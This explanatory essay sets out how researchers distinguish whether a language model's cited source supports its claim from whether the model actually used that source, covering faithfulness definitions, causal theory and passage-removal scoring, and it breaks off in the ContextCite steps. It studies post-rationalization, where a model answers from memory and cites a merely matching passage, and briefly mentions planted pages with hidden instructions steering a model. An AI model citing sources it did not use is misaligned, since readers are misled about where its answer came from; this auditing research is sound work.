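# Did the model use the source it cites? Citation correctness and citation faithfulness in language models

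## What a citation in an AI answer claims

Many AI systems that answer questions cite sources, usually with numbered markers that point to web pages or documents the system has fetched. Readers can use these to check the answer. Researchers distinguish two properties of these citations. Citation correctness means that the cited passage supports the claim. Citation faithfulness means that the passage supports the claim and also influenced the model when it produced the claim. A correct citation can be unfaithful, and readers can't tell this from the answer alone.

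*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) explains citation faithfulness with the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The system fetches some passages and the model writes, "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]." Passage 1 does contain that sentence. The model could have produced this identical output in two ways. It may have taken "Berlin" from passage 1. Or it may have learned the answer in training, so that it would have written "Berlin" with no passages at all, and cited passage 1 because the passage happened to agree.

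A citation such as "[1]" implies two things: that passage 1 supports the answer, and that the answer came from passage 1. Readers can check the first by opening the passage, but not the second. They rely on both, because they trust the answer about as much as they trust the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of the mechanism inside models, calls the faithfulness of citations "a critical, unverified assumption". Where the answer came from also affects how much evidence the reader has. According to *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model that would have given the answer anyway independently corroborates whoever supplied it, while a model that gives the answer only because someone supplied it adds no evidence.

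### Context, memory and the tools for telling them apart

The system in the example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches for passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. These passages are called the retrieved context. In the system that Wallat and colleagues tested, the context was five chunks of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).

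The model also has parametric memory, which is the information stored in its weights (the numbers, or parameters, that make up the model) during training. Nobody can read a fact and its source directly from the weights. Memory and context usually agree on well-known facts, which is why the Berlin example is hard.

One way to examine the difference is to use probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) writes this as p(R | C, Q), the probability of response R given context C and query Q. These products get very small, so researchers take the logarithm. The log-probability is zero for an answer the model is certain to give and becomes more negative as the answer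 gets less likely.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 with passage 1 in the prompt and 0.8 without it. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −0.105 to −0.223, a drop of about 0.12. Now suppose the question is the founding year of an obscure village, and the model gives the right year a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.01 without it. That drop is 4.5. Both answers may have a correct citation, but only the second clearly needed its passage.

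A support checker is a model that reads only a passage and a claim and judges whether the passage entails the claim. It is often a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, trained on pairs of texts to decide whether one follows from the other, but sometimes developers use a general-purpose language model instead. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists three common standards of support, which vary in strictness: the source contains the exact words, the claim is a valid paraphrase of something in the source, or the claim follows logically from the source. Most automated scoring of citations uses the third.

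A support checker takes only the passage and the claim as input. These are the same in both histories of the Berlin answer, so the checker must give both the same score, however good it is. I don't think we need an experiment to establish this, and the existing experiment is a bit harder to interpret than it looks.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they labelled the claim as coming from memory. They then tested whether entailment checkers could identify the memory claims, and on all six models the results were indistinguishable from guessing. But the replacement removes the true value from every passage, so in this data a claim from memory contradicts the passage it cites, and a good checker should have detected that. On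 one model, the memory claims even got a higher average entailment score than the other claims (0.329 against 0.214). The experiment therefore shows that checkers miss contradictions about details like dates, which is a separate weakness from being unable to tell where a claim came from.

### How citations get made

Developers produce citations in roughly three ways, and the order of the steps limits what a citation can mean.

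In the simplest approach, generate-then-retrieve, the model answers without sources and a later step searches for documents that agree. Such a citation cannot be faithful, because the model did not have the passage when it wrote the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found 126 approaches that draw on external evidence. Of these, 18% look for the evidence only after the answer exists, while 58% retrieve it beforehand.

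Other systems fetch passages first, let the model write an uncited answer from them, and then run a new search to attach citations. The model may well have used the fetched passages, but the citing step matches documents to the finished text without any information about which passage the model used. Wallat and colleagues call both of these methods "unfaithful to the model by design". For the method that fetches passages first, that criticism applies to the procedure more than to each citation, since the later search might find the same passage the model used, though nobody could tell this from the output.

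The remaining method is to have the model write the answer and its citation markers together. Only this method cites in a process that could reflect what the model drew on, and Wallat and colleagues say that it may be faithful but is not guaranteed to be. Data from Abbas and colleagues support that caution. In the four larger models they tested, between 89% and 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, within a few points of the rate for claims from the passages, so a marker's presence doesn't indicate where a claim came from. Citations described as inline may also be added to an answer that already exists. Command-R+, the model in the Wallat study, follows a template from its developer, Cohere, in which it predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

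People choosing between these routes mostly consider things other than whether the model used the source. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared inline citing with citing after a draft and recommended the latter as the default for high-stakes uses. On ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers, their advanced post-hoc method covered 75% of the reference citations with 42% correctness, while the inline method covered 37% with 21% correctness. Human annotators also preferred post-hoc answers, judging 78% of them fully backed by their sources, compared with 69% of inline answers. The advice is reasonable if the aim is to give readers something to check. But none of these measures tests whether the model used the sources it cites, so a hospital that follows the advice would get better-supported citations that could be faithful only by chance.

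### The definition, and four cases

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions. Take a statement in the answer, the claim that underlies it, and the set of documents the system retrieved. The citation is faithful if:

1. the cited document is among the retrieved documents;
2. the document supports the claim;
3. the document causally affected the claim.

The distinction between statement and claim matters because models often attach a citation marker to only a few words, and those words can appear in a passage that doesn't support the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), the median cited span was four tokens. For example, "Berlin" appears in a passage that reads "Berlin has the best night-life", but that passage does not support the claim that Berlin is the capital. The 2024 preprint set the conditions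 on the statement, and the published version moved them to the claim.

The causal condition is the difficult one. Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, but they offer two testable consequences. If the relevant information in the document changes, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it differently, for example from other evidence or from memory. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same. Their experiment, which planted words from the answer in other passages, tests the second consequence. What should count as "causally affected" is open to dispute, but even a simple yes or no, combined with whether the citation is correct, gives four cases.

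| | The passage affected the claim | The passage did not affect the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the claim | Correct and faithful. The model took "Berlin" from passage 1 and cites passage 1. | Correct but unfaithful. The model had "Berlin" from training and cites passage 1 because it agrees. |
| The passage does not support the claim | Used but incorrect. The model drew on a passage that says only that Bonn is no longer the capital, and cites it for "Berlin". | Neither. The model had "Berlin" from training and cites the night-life passage because the word is there. |

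A support checker sorts citations into the rows of this table. It takes a test of use to sort them into the columns.

A model can use a source and still cite it incorrectly. This case is easy to forget but often the most useful to find. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a search for influential passages finds the one the model misread, so a person can see what went wrong.

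The right-hand column covers post-rationalization, in which the model produces a claim without the passage and then cites a passage that seems to fit, perhaps by matching words. Wallat and colleagues apply the term whether or not the passage supports the claim, so it covers both cells. Abbas and colleagues use it only for citations that are correct but unfaithful. The wider sense is better for an auditor, since the same behavior can produce citations in either cell. Because the definitions differ, rates from different papers may not be comparable.

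Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Abbas and colleagues found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. The first rate is a share of citations, while the second is a share of claims that contain a replaceable value. The models Abbas and colleagues tested have at most about 15 billion parameters, and Khan and Bhuyan worked on free-tier hardware, so we can't infer much about large commercial assistants from either rate.

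### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues introduced an older pair of terms that covers much of the same ground. They noticed that two research communities were using "attribution" for different things. Citation researchers meant finding a source that supports an output (corroborative attribution), while training-data researchers meant finding the sources that caused it (contributive attribution).

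In their formal scheme, each kind of attribution has an evaluator, a function that takes a piece of the output and a source and returns a score. A corroborative evaluator compares what the two texts say, so the same sources would still corroborate a sentence if a different model had produced it. A contributive evaluator is specific to one model and depends on what that model would have produced without the source.

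In the 2023 definition, "without this source" means that the model was trained without it, because contributive sources there are training documents. An appendix suggests leaving the source out of the prompt instead, which is the version that matters for cited answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their method on that idea. They call the problem context attribution and score how much each part of the prompt contributed to a given output. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adopts the same definition but cautions that the score depends on both the context and the model, and that knowledge in the weights can mask the effect of a passage.

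"Correct" means the same as "corroborative", but a faithful citation must be both corroborative and contributive. The misread passage above, for example, is contributive but not faithful.

The terms reflect a disagreement about what citations are for. *Citation Failure* (2025) states that citations are meant to corroborate, and treats whether the source contributed to the answer as a related but distinct matter. Wallat and colleagues hold that an attribution should signify where the information came from, and they cite a dictionary that defines "attribute" as explaining by indicating a cause. The definition doesn't settle much, because scholars routinely cite papers they found after making up their minds, and readers still accept those citations as evidence. The stronger argument for the causal reading is that RAG systems are promoted as drawing their answers from the documents, and a citation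 marker next to a sentence encourages readers to believe this.

### "Faithfulness" in evaluation tools

On dashboards for auditing cited answers, "faithfulness" usually refers to whether the retrieved text supports the answer, not whether the model used the source it cites. The *Faithfulness* metric in Ragas, a library for evaluating RAG systems, splits an answer into claims, checks whether each one can be inferred from the retrieved context, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula under explainability and transparency. Databricks describes the metric as whether the output is factually consistent with the retrieval context.

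Under that formula, the Berlin answer scores 1 out of 1 because the context supports its only claim, and it would get this score even if the model had ignored every passage. The score would also be the same if the marker pointed to the night-life passage, because it depends on whether the context as a whole supports the answer, not on the citations. So a high score does not establish citation correctness either.

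Descriptions of how the tools calculate scores don't always match. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes a last step that divides the number of contradicting statements by the total. Read literally, this would give worse answers higher scores, the opposite of the Ragas formula. It may be a documentation error, but it is worth checking before comparing scores from two dashboards.

Research papers have the same problem. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" for answers whose citations fail to support their claims, which is a failure of correctness. *CiteEval* (2025) has annotators label where each sentence of an answer came from, but a sentence counts as the model's own knowledge only if nobody could find it in, or infer it from, the question, the passages or the rest of the response. "Berlin" would get the retrieval label in both histories, so the label doesn't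 show where the model got the answer. Schreieder and colleagues collected 300 evaluation metrics and sorted them into seven dimensions, none of which is whether the model used its source.

The quickest way to find out what a reported score means is to look at its inputs. A score computed from only the question, the answer and the passages measures whether the passages support the answer. Determining whether the model used those passages requires something more, such as a second run with a changed prompt, the model's probabilities, or an examination of its internals.

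## Deciding what "relied on" should mean, and when it matters

An auditor has to decide what "the model relied on passage 1" means before changing a prompt and rerunning it. The phrase has at least four possible meanings, and the same citation can satisfy one but not another.

### Necessity, sufficiency, origin and placement

**Necessity** is whether the answer would change without the passage. The auditor deletes passage 1, keeps everything else and runs the question again.

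**Sufficiency** is whether the passage would produce the answer without the others. To test it, the auditor keeps passage 1 and deletes the rest. The auditor also needs a run with no passages, because a model that knows the capital of Germany will write "Berlin" even if its only passage is unrelated. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* accounts for this by dividing the accuracy gained from the selected passages by the accuracy gained from the full context, with both gains measured against the model's accuracy with no context.

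A passage can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient, and the reverse. Suppose a model that knows nothing about Germany is asked "How many people live in Germany's capital?" and is given one passage that names the capital and another that gives Berlin's population. The model needs both passages, so each is necessary but not sufficient. If two passages each contain the whole answer, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

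**Origin** is whether the stated value, here "Berlin", came from the passages or from memory. In the false-value test by Abbas and colleagues, a claim counts as coming from memory if the model keeps the old value. They edit every passage, including the titles, and discard a case as undetermined if the model reports both values or neither. They also exclude questions that contain the value, such as "Is Berlin the capital of Germany?", because they can't edit the question. Because they edit all the passages at once, the test can't show whether the value came from passage 1 in particular.

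**Placement** is whether the use of passage 1 caused the marker "[1]". A model could take "Berlin" from passage 3 and still cite passage 1 because passage 1's sentence is a closer match. Rewarding correct answers may not prevent this. On four datasets, Khan and Bhuyan compared three existing agents, trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, they could not distinguish the change in post-rationalization from zero, and in the twelfth the trained agent was 3.0 points worse. They note that the training objectives included no term for whether the cited passage produced the sentence.

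These questions are easy to merge by accident. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence in generated answers, sensibly scores influence separately from answer correctness and from whether the cited titles match the expected ones. But it counts a passage as influential if removing it changes either the answer or the citation pattern. Taken literally, that test counts almost every cited passage as influential, because a model can't properly cite a passage that has been removed. An auditor should record changes to the answer separately from changes to the citations.

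### When several sources would each have given the answer

Suppose the system retrieves passage 1, "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and passage 3, a travel guide that also calls Berlin the capital. The model also learned this fact in training, and it answers "Berlin [1]". The answer is overdetermined, because either passage or the model's memory would have been enough to produce it.

| Question | What the auditor does | What happens | What follows |
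|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Deletes passage 1, then passage 3, then both | The model writes "Berlin" every time | No passage was necessary |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only passage 1 | The model writes "Berlin", as it does with no passages | Passage 1 adds nothing measurable to memory |
| Origin | Changes "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in both passages | The model may write either city | "Hamburg" points to the passages and "Berlin" to memory, though neither proves what happened in the original run |
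| Placement | Plants the answer's words elsewhere, or examines the model's internals | The marker may stay or move | The answer "Berlin" alone is no evidence either way |

The model may still have copied the word from passage 1. Deleting passages cannot rule this out, because the model then supplies the word from memory every time.

Overdetermination between passages is easier to handle because an auditor can delete passages in groups, whereas editing the prompt can't remove the model's knowledge of Berlin. In an invented example, two passages give the founding year of an obscure village, which the model doesn't otherwise know. The model gives the right year a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with only one, and 0.01 with neither. Deleting one passage at a time suggests that the passages hardly mattered, but deleting both shows that the model needed at least one of them.

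Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. They found three assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness. One, which they are careful not to endorse, is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. This assumption is false in the village example, because the effect of deleting one passage depends on whether the other is still there.

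### Dependence and production

Philosophers of causation have worked on the same problem for decades. David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis considered this kind of dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary.

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), illustrates this with two expert rock-throwers, Suzy and Billy. Both throw at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, yet her throw obviously caused it. Hall concludes that there are two kinds of causation, dependence and production, where production means that one event helps to bring another about.

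Removal tests measure dependence, which is whether the answer would change without the passage. People who say that an answer "came from passage 1" usually mean production, which is whether the model actually got the answer from that passage. If the model copied "Berlin" from passage 1 but would otherwise have remembered it, passage 1 is like Suzy's rock, which broke the bottle, and memory is like Billy's, which would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown.

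One possible fix is to look for smaller differences. Suzy's rock broke the bottle slightly earlier than Billy's would have, and deleting passage 1 may slightly lower the probability of "Berlin". Lewis also defined dependence for chance events, requiring that the effect would have been much less probable without the cause. This definition suits language models, which output probabilities, but it doesn't specify whether a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 counts as "much less".

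Hall thinks that small differences in an effect don't show what caused it. A gust of wind can alter the path of Suzy's rock, and so the way the bottle breaks, without causing it to break. In a variation that he credits to Steve Yablo, Billy also throws a computer-guided rock, which would have shattered the bottle in exactly the same way at exactly the same time if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Suzy's throw then makes no difference to the shattering, but it still breaks the bottle. Similarly, deleting a passage that the model didn't use can slightly change the output probabilities just by shortening the prompt, and deleting one that it copied from may leave them unchanged.

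Dependence without production is also possible. In another of Hall's examples, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy's bomber. The bombing depends on Billy, who was hundreds of miles away and had no physical connection to it. In a retrieval version, suppose passage 2 is an old encyclopedia entry that lists Bonn as the capital, and passage 4 contains only a note that the entry is out of date. Without passage 4, the model would have answered "Bonn". The answer "Berlin" therefore depends on passage 4, and a removal test would rank that passage highly, even though it doesn't mention Berlin and could not be a correct citation for the claim.

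In the bottle example, only one process finishes. Lewis set aside cases in which more than one finishes, such as several assassins whose bullets hit at once, because he thought people had no clear judgments about them. Language models may often produce such cases. Many components of the network add to the score of each candidate token, so the passage and memory can both raise the score of "Berlin" during the same computation. If they do, there may be no fact about which one the word came from, only about how much each contributed.

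Definitions of faithfulness handle this mixed case differently. Wallat and colleagues require that the document causally affected the claim, which seems to allow for some help from memory. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which presents an agent for sustainable finance, restates their definition and adds that the model used the document "rather than relying on its internal parametric memory". That wording leaves it unclear whether a claim that drew on both counts as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg offer a better approach, which is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For citations, that could mean reporting that a system's citations reflect the sources it used for claims about obscure dates but not for claims about capital cities.

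Looking inside the model also makes most sense in the overdetermined cases. Many other cases can be settled by rerunning the model with an edited prompt, which uses only input and output. *How Do LLMs Cite?* states that faithfulness cannot be observed from input and output alone, but this applies to a single answer. For the cases that reruns cannot settle, Hall discusses Lewis's suggestion that whether a process is causal should depend on the process itself and not on bystanders. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the outcome would have depended on a matching throw made without Billy there. To apply this, researchers could give a model a sentence naming the capital of an invented country, which it cannot already know, and record the internal steps by which the name reaches the answer. Finding the same steps in the Berlin run would be evidence of production even though no deletion changes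 the output.

### A passage's text and the knowledge it carries

"Passage 1 contributed" is ambiguous in another way, because it could refer to the passage's text or to the knowledge the text carries. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* illustrates this distinction with a documentation passage which says that programmers can use the command `df.append()` in version 1.x of pandas, a software library for data analysis. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a score near zero even though the answer depends on the fact it states.

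The paper treats the low score as a failure because a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away evidence a reader needs. That is a good reason not to use removal scores to decide which passages to show, but a weaker reason to say that the passage contributed. If a passage counts as a contributor because the model used the same knowledge somewhere in its processing, then a passage the model ignored can count too, and contribution becomes hard to distinguish from support. For a citation to be faithful, the document itself has to affect the claim.

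The paper also ties necessity and sufficiency to correct answers, so a passage is necessary if the model gets the question wrong without it. This doesn't work for an auditor investigating an error, because the passage that misled the model contributed nothing to a correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly advise against using human-provided correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because people need explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones. For an audit, the better comparison is with the answer the model actually gave.

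### The two necessary conditions

Wallat and colleagues do not choose among these senses of causation. Like a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, which they follow, they doubt that any single test can establish faithfulness, so they give two testable consequences of their definition. Both are necessary conditions, but meeting them doesn't prove a citation faithful, and showing that a citation fails them is harder than it looks.

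One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions covers altered facts. If an auditor changes "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in passage 1, the model may still give the same answer, provided it gets there by another route. The citation fails only if the model reaches the same answer in the same way as before. The output doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer, so an unchanged answer alone doesn't show that the citation was unfaithful.

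Abbas and colleagues would still label that claim as coming from memory, provided they had edited every passage. The two approaches differ when a model copied "Berlin" in the original run and turned to memory only because the edited passages looked wrong. This is presumably more likely with a famous capital than with the date of a minor treaty, where a false value raises no suspicion.

A changed answer is stronger evidence. Hall describes a later proposal by Lewis on which one event causes another if different versions of the first would have led to different versions of the second. Editing a passage, unlike deleting it, tests for this kind of dependence. If the model still writes "Berlin" with both passages deleted but writes "Hamburg" with both edited, its answer didn't depend on the passages being there, but it did depend on what they said. Most people would call that reliance, and a removal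 test would miss it.

The other condition is that adding irrelevant text should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. If the auditor adds a page about tulips and the citation moves to it, something is wrong. But a model is unlikely to cite a page purely about tulips, so testers usually plant words from the answer in the added text. If the page contains "Berlin", the model might take the word from there on the second run, and then the new citation is accurate for that run. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the model's internal process stays the same when documents are added, and that checking this would require examining its internal states.

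A model can also easily pass the condition for the wrong reason. If it always answers from memory and then cites the first passage with a matching sentence, it will ignore the tulips every time. If the system samples its output at random, a citation marker can move between two runs of the same prompt, so the auditor needs to rerun some unedited prompts for comparison.

### Whether reliance matters when the citation is correct

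One objection to auditing reliance is that readers want to know whether a claim is true, and they can check whether the cited passage supports it by opening the passage. How the model arrived at the claim is irrelevant, just as a proof is no worse because the mathematician believed the theorem before finding it. Reliance can even point to the wrong passage, because a model may rely on one it misread, which is worthless as evidence, and ignore one that settles the question. On this view, an audit of reliance replaces an easy check that works with a laborious one that sometimes has no answer.

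This is largely right for a reader with one claim to check, but it fails when someone has to combine the answer with other evidence or needs to know how the system will behave.

Whether a model relied on the source it cites matters when a reader counts the source and the model's answer as separate evidence. Suppose a reader starts undecided about a yes-or-no claim. A source that is right 90% of the time supports it, and so does a model whose memory is right 80% of the time on such claims. If the model reached its view independently of the source, the odds in favor of the claim are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If it only repeated the source, the probability is still 90%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises when someone gives three models the same passages and counts three agreeing answers as three confirmations. An unfaithful citation may therefore leave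 the reader with more evidence than a faithful one, but it may not, since the model could have learned the claim in training from the page it cites.

**Corrections and withdrawals.** Suppose a hospital's assistant gives a dose of 10 mg and cites the current guideline. The guideline then changes to 5 mg, and the hospital updates its documents. The assistant's answer will change if it took the dose from the passage, but if it answers from memory, it may keep giving 10 mg and cite a page that now gives 5 mg. A support check on the old answer would have found nothing wrong. Worledge and colleagues make the related point that methods that only look for supporting sources give developers little help in correcting the model when an output turns out to be false.

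The hospital needs to know how the answer will change if the source is corrected or withdrawn, so dependence is enough, and it doesn't need to know what produced the original answer. Editing the passage simulates a correction, and deleting it simulates a withdrawal. The two tests can give different results, as they do for Berlin.

**Tracing a wrong or planted document.** Here the goal is to explain an answer the model has already given, so production matters more. If someone plants a false page in a company's document store, the model may repeat the falsehood and cite a respectable source for it. A reader who opens that source will see that it doesn't support the claim, but won't learn where the claim came from. Searching for text similar to the answer may find the planted page if it states the falsehood openly, but is less likely to if the page contains hidden instructions that steer the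 model without resembling the answer.

An error can also enter before the cited text is written. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one agent collects notes and another, the orchestrator, writes the report. In one case, the collecting agent attached a citation to figures that the source didn't support, and the orchestrator copied both into the report. The orchestrator's sentence matched its note, so the mistake could be traced only by checking the note against the source. Checking only the report against the source would have shown that the figures were unsupported, but not which agent needed fixing.

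*How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that citations matter most to people who rely on AI for information and lack the expertise to assess the documents. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who believes an explanation shows how a model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

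This reply is weaker than it first appears. A patient who can't tell whether a medical paper supports a claim needs someone competent to check, and knowing that the model used the paper doesn't replace that check. Knowing whether the model relied on the paper does help when support is a matter of degree. A model that picks an answer first and then searches for a passage that supports it can skip passages that conflict with it. The reader sees one respectable source in favor and no sign that others supported a different answer, and even an expert who checks only the cited passage won't notice.

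The objection holds when the reader can open the passage, can judge it, and needs only that one claim. A tourist who asks for the capital of Germany loses nothing if the model answered from memory rather than from the cited source. An editor who checks every reference in a finished article against its source also loses nothing, because later changes in the model's behavior won't alter the printed text.

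## Removing passages to see what the answer depended on

When researchers delete a passage to test whether an answer depended on it, they usually don't ask the model for a new answer. They keep the original answer and measure how likely the model would have been to write it with the passage missing. For one answer, the procedure is:

1. Save the prompt, the passages and the answer from a normal run.
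2. Split the answer into claims and take out the citation markers.
3. Compute the log-probability of each claim with all the passages in the prompt.
4. Delete one passage, keep everything else, and compute the log-probability of the same claim again.
5. Subtract the new value from the old one, put the passage back, and repeat with the next passage.

The difference is the passage's leave-one-out score for that claim:

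score of passage *i* = log p(claim | all passages) − log p(claim | all passages except *i*)

The first section's drops of 0.12 for Berlin and 4.5 for the village's founding year were leave-one-out scores. A score of *s* means the passage made the claim e^*s* times as likely, so 0.12 is a factor of 1.13 and 4.5 is a factor of 90. To count how many sources matter to a typical statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a source relevant if excluding it changed the probability by a factor of two or more, which is a score of about 0.7.

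A claim's position in the answer affects its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of a statement given the prompt and the response so far. If the first sentence of the answer gives the village's founding year and the last sentence repeats it, the last sentence will score near zero for every passage, because the model can copy the year from its own earlier text. An auditor should therefore score a fact where it first appears.

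A sentence can also get a high score for its phrasing alone, because deleting a passage makes phrases copied from it less likely even if the model already knew the fact. Scoring only the words that state the fact, such as the year, helps. Some researchers divide the drop by the number of tokens in the claim, which makes long and short claims comparable but spreads a large drop on one word over the whole sentence. A drop of 4.5 that comes entirely from the year becomes 0.45 in a ten-token claim.

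### Choices that change the result

Scoring the original answer with each passage removed in turn involves no sampling noise, but it measures only how much less likely that exact text becomes. Generating a new answer shows what the model would have written instead. Without passage 1 it might still write "Berlin", switch to "Bonn" or decline to answer. Regeneration also works on commercial services that don't return probabilities for text the auditor supplies. However, wording varies between runs, so the auditor needs several runs for each deletion and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same.

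Even when the auditor scores a fixed text, the choice of text affects the result. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared scoring a preset answer with scoring whatever the model wrote from each prompt. When the prompt held more passages, the model wrote longer and more hedged answers, which shrank the drop per token for reasons unrelated to use. The researchers set a cutoff using passages fetched for other questions, then applied it to passages that were fetched for the same question but didn't contain the answer. About the intended share of these passages exceeded the cutoff with the preset answer, but up to 37% did with the model's own answers. The researchers call these apparent false positives in the text, but acknowledge in a figure caption that passages without the answer may legitimately shape what a model writes. Auditors nearly always score the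 model's own answer, so a high score for a passage that doesn't contain the fact isn't necessarily a mistake.

The auditor also has to choose how much text to delete at a time. Citations usually point to passages, so the passage is the natural unit for checking them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly delete single sentences, which locates the line that mattered but takes more runs. It also gives a wrong result more often, because documents repeat information. If a title and an opening sentence both give the founding year, the model can still find it after either one is deleted.

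Deleting a passage shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. It can also renumber the remaining passages, so that part of the drop in score comes from the changed labels. The labels should stay fixed, as they do in Liu and colleagues' test, so that passage 2 is still called passage 2 after passage 1 is deleted. To keep positions fixed as well, an auditor can replace the passage with neutral text of the same length. Liu and colleagues tried both deletion and replacement. As prompts got wider, scores fell at almost the same rate with either method, so shifting positions did not explain their results.

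Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, which can completely hide the answer's dependence on a passage. Suppose the reasoning includes "passage 1 gives the year as 1374". If the auditor deletes passage 1 but keeps that reasoning in the prompt, the answer's score will barely change, because the model can copy 1374 from the reasoning. An answer from memory would give the same result.

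The auditor can get around this in three ways. The first is to score the reasoning and the answer together as one text. This captures the dependence, but every phrase in the reasoning that mentions the passage also adds to the score. The second is to regenerate the reasoning without the passage, which shows whether the model can reach the same answer another way. This is the only option when a service hides the reasoning. The third is to test separately whether the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning depends on the passage. Researchers trace the sources of an agent's claims in much the same way.

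### Two passages that state the same fact

Return to the village whose founding year appears in two passages, A and B. With slightly different invented numbers, the claim has these log-probabilities:

- −0.1 with both passages in the prompt
- −0.15 with only one, whichever it is
- −3.0 with neither

Deleting A lowers the claim's log-probability from −0.1 to −0.15, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.05, and B's is the same. Neither passage counts as relevant by the factor-of-two standard, yet together they raise the claim's probability from about 0.05 to 0.90.

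The score is small because leave-one-out measures the effect of A only in a prompt that contains B. The Shapley value, from game theory, also measures it in prompts without B. To compute it, we add the passages to an empty prompt one at a time and average the rise in log-probability when A is added over all possible orders. If A is added first, the log-probability rises from −3.0 to −0.15, a gain of 2.85. If A is added after B, it rises from −0.15 to −0.1, a gain of 0.05. A's Shapley value is therefore (2.85 + 0.05) / 2 = 1.45. B's is also 1.45, and the two add up to 2.9, the whole difference between having both passages and having neither. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.1.

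For *n* passages the formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the log-probability of the claim when the prompt contains only the passages in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out passage *i*. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the passages in S go in before *i*.

A Shapley value can't replace the leave-one-out score, though, because different situations can produce the same value. Suppose the question needs both passages, as the earlier one about the population of Germany's capital did. A then adds nothing if it goes in first and 2.9 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is again 1.45.

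| | Both passages | Only one | Neither | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | −0.1 | −0.15 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| The answer needs both | −0.1 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 2.9 | 1.45 |

With both numbers, an auditor can tell that A and B are substitutes in the top row and that each is necessary in the bottom row. The leave-one-out score alone makes the substitutes look useless, and the Shapley value alone does not show that either one could be removed without affecting the answer.

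Like other removal scores, the Shapley value can't show which passage the model copied. If the model took the year from A and ignored B, both would still get 1.45. Computing the value exactly also requires running the model on every subset of the passages, which takes 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than a million for twenty.

For most audits, deleting passages as a group is a fix that takes less compute. A support checker can find every passage that states the fact, and deleting them all in one run gives a score of 2.9 for A and B together. If the group's score is also small, the model could probably have answered from memory.

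### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues built, also tests combinations of sources, but only a small random sample of them. For one statement in an answer, it works like this:

1. Split the context into sources, which are sentences by default.
2. Pick a random subset of the sources, so that each has an even chance of staying in, and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability *p* of the original statement with that subset.
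4. Convert it to a logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few dozen subsets.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present.
7. Use the weight that the model gives each source as its score.

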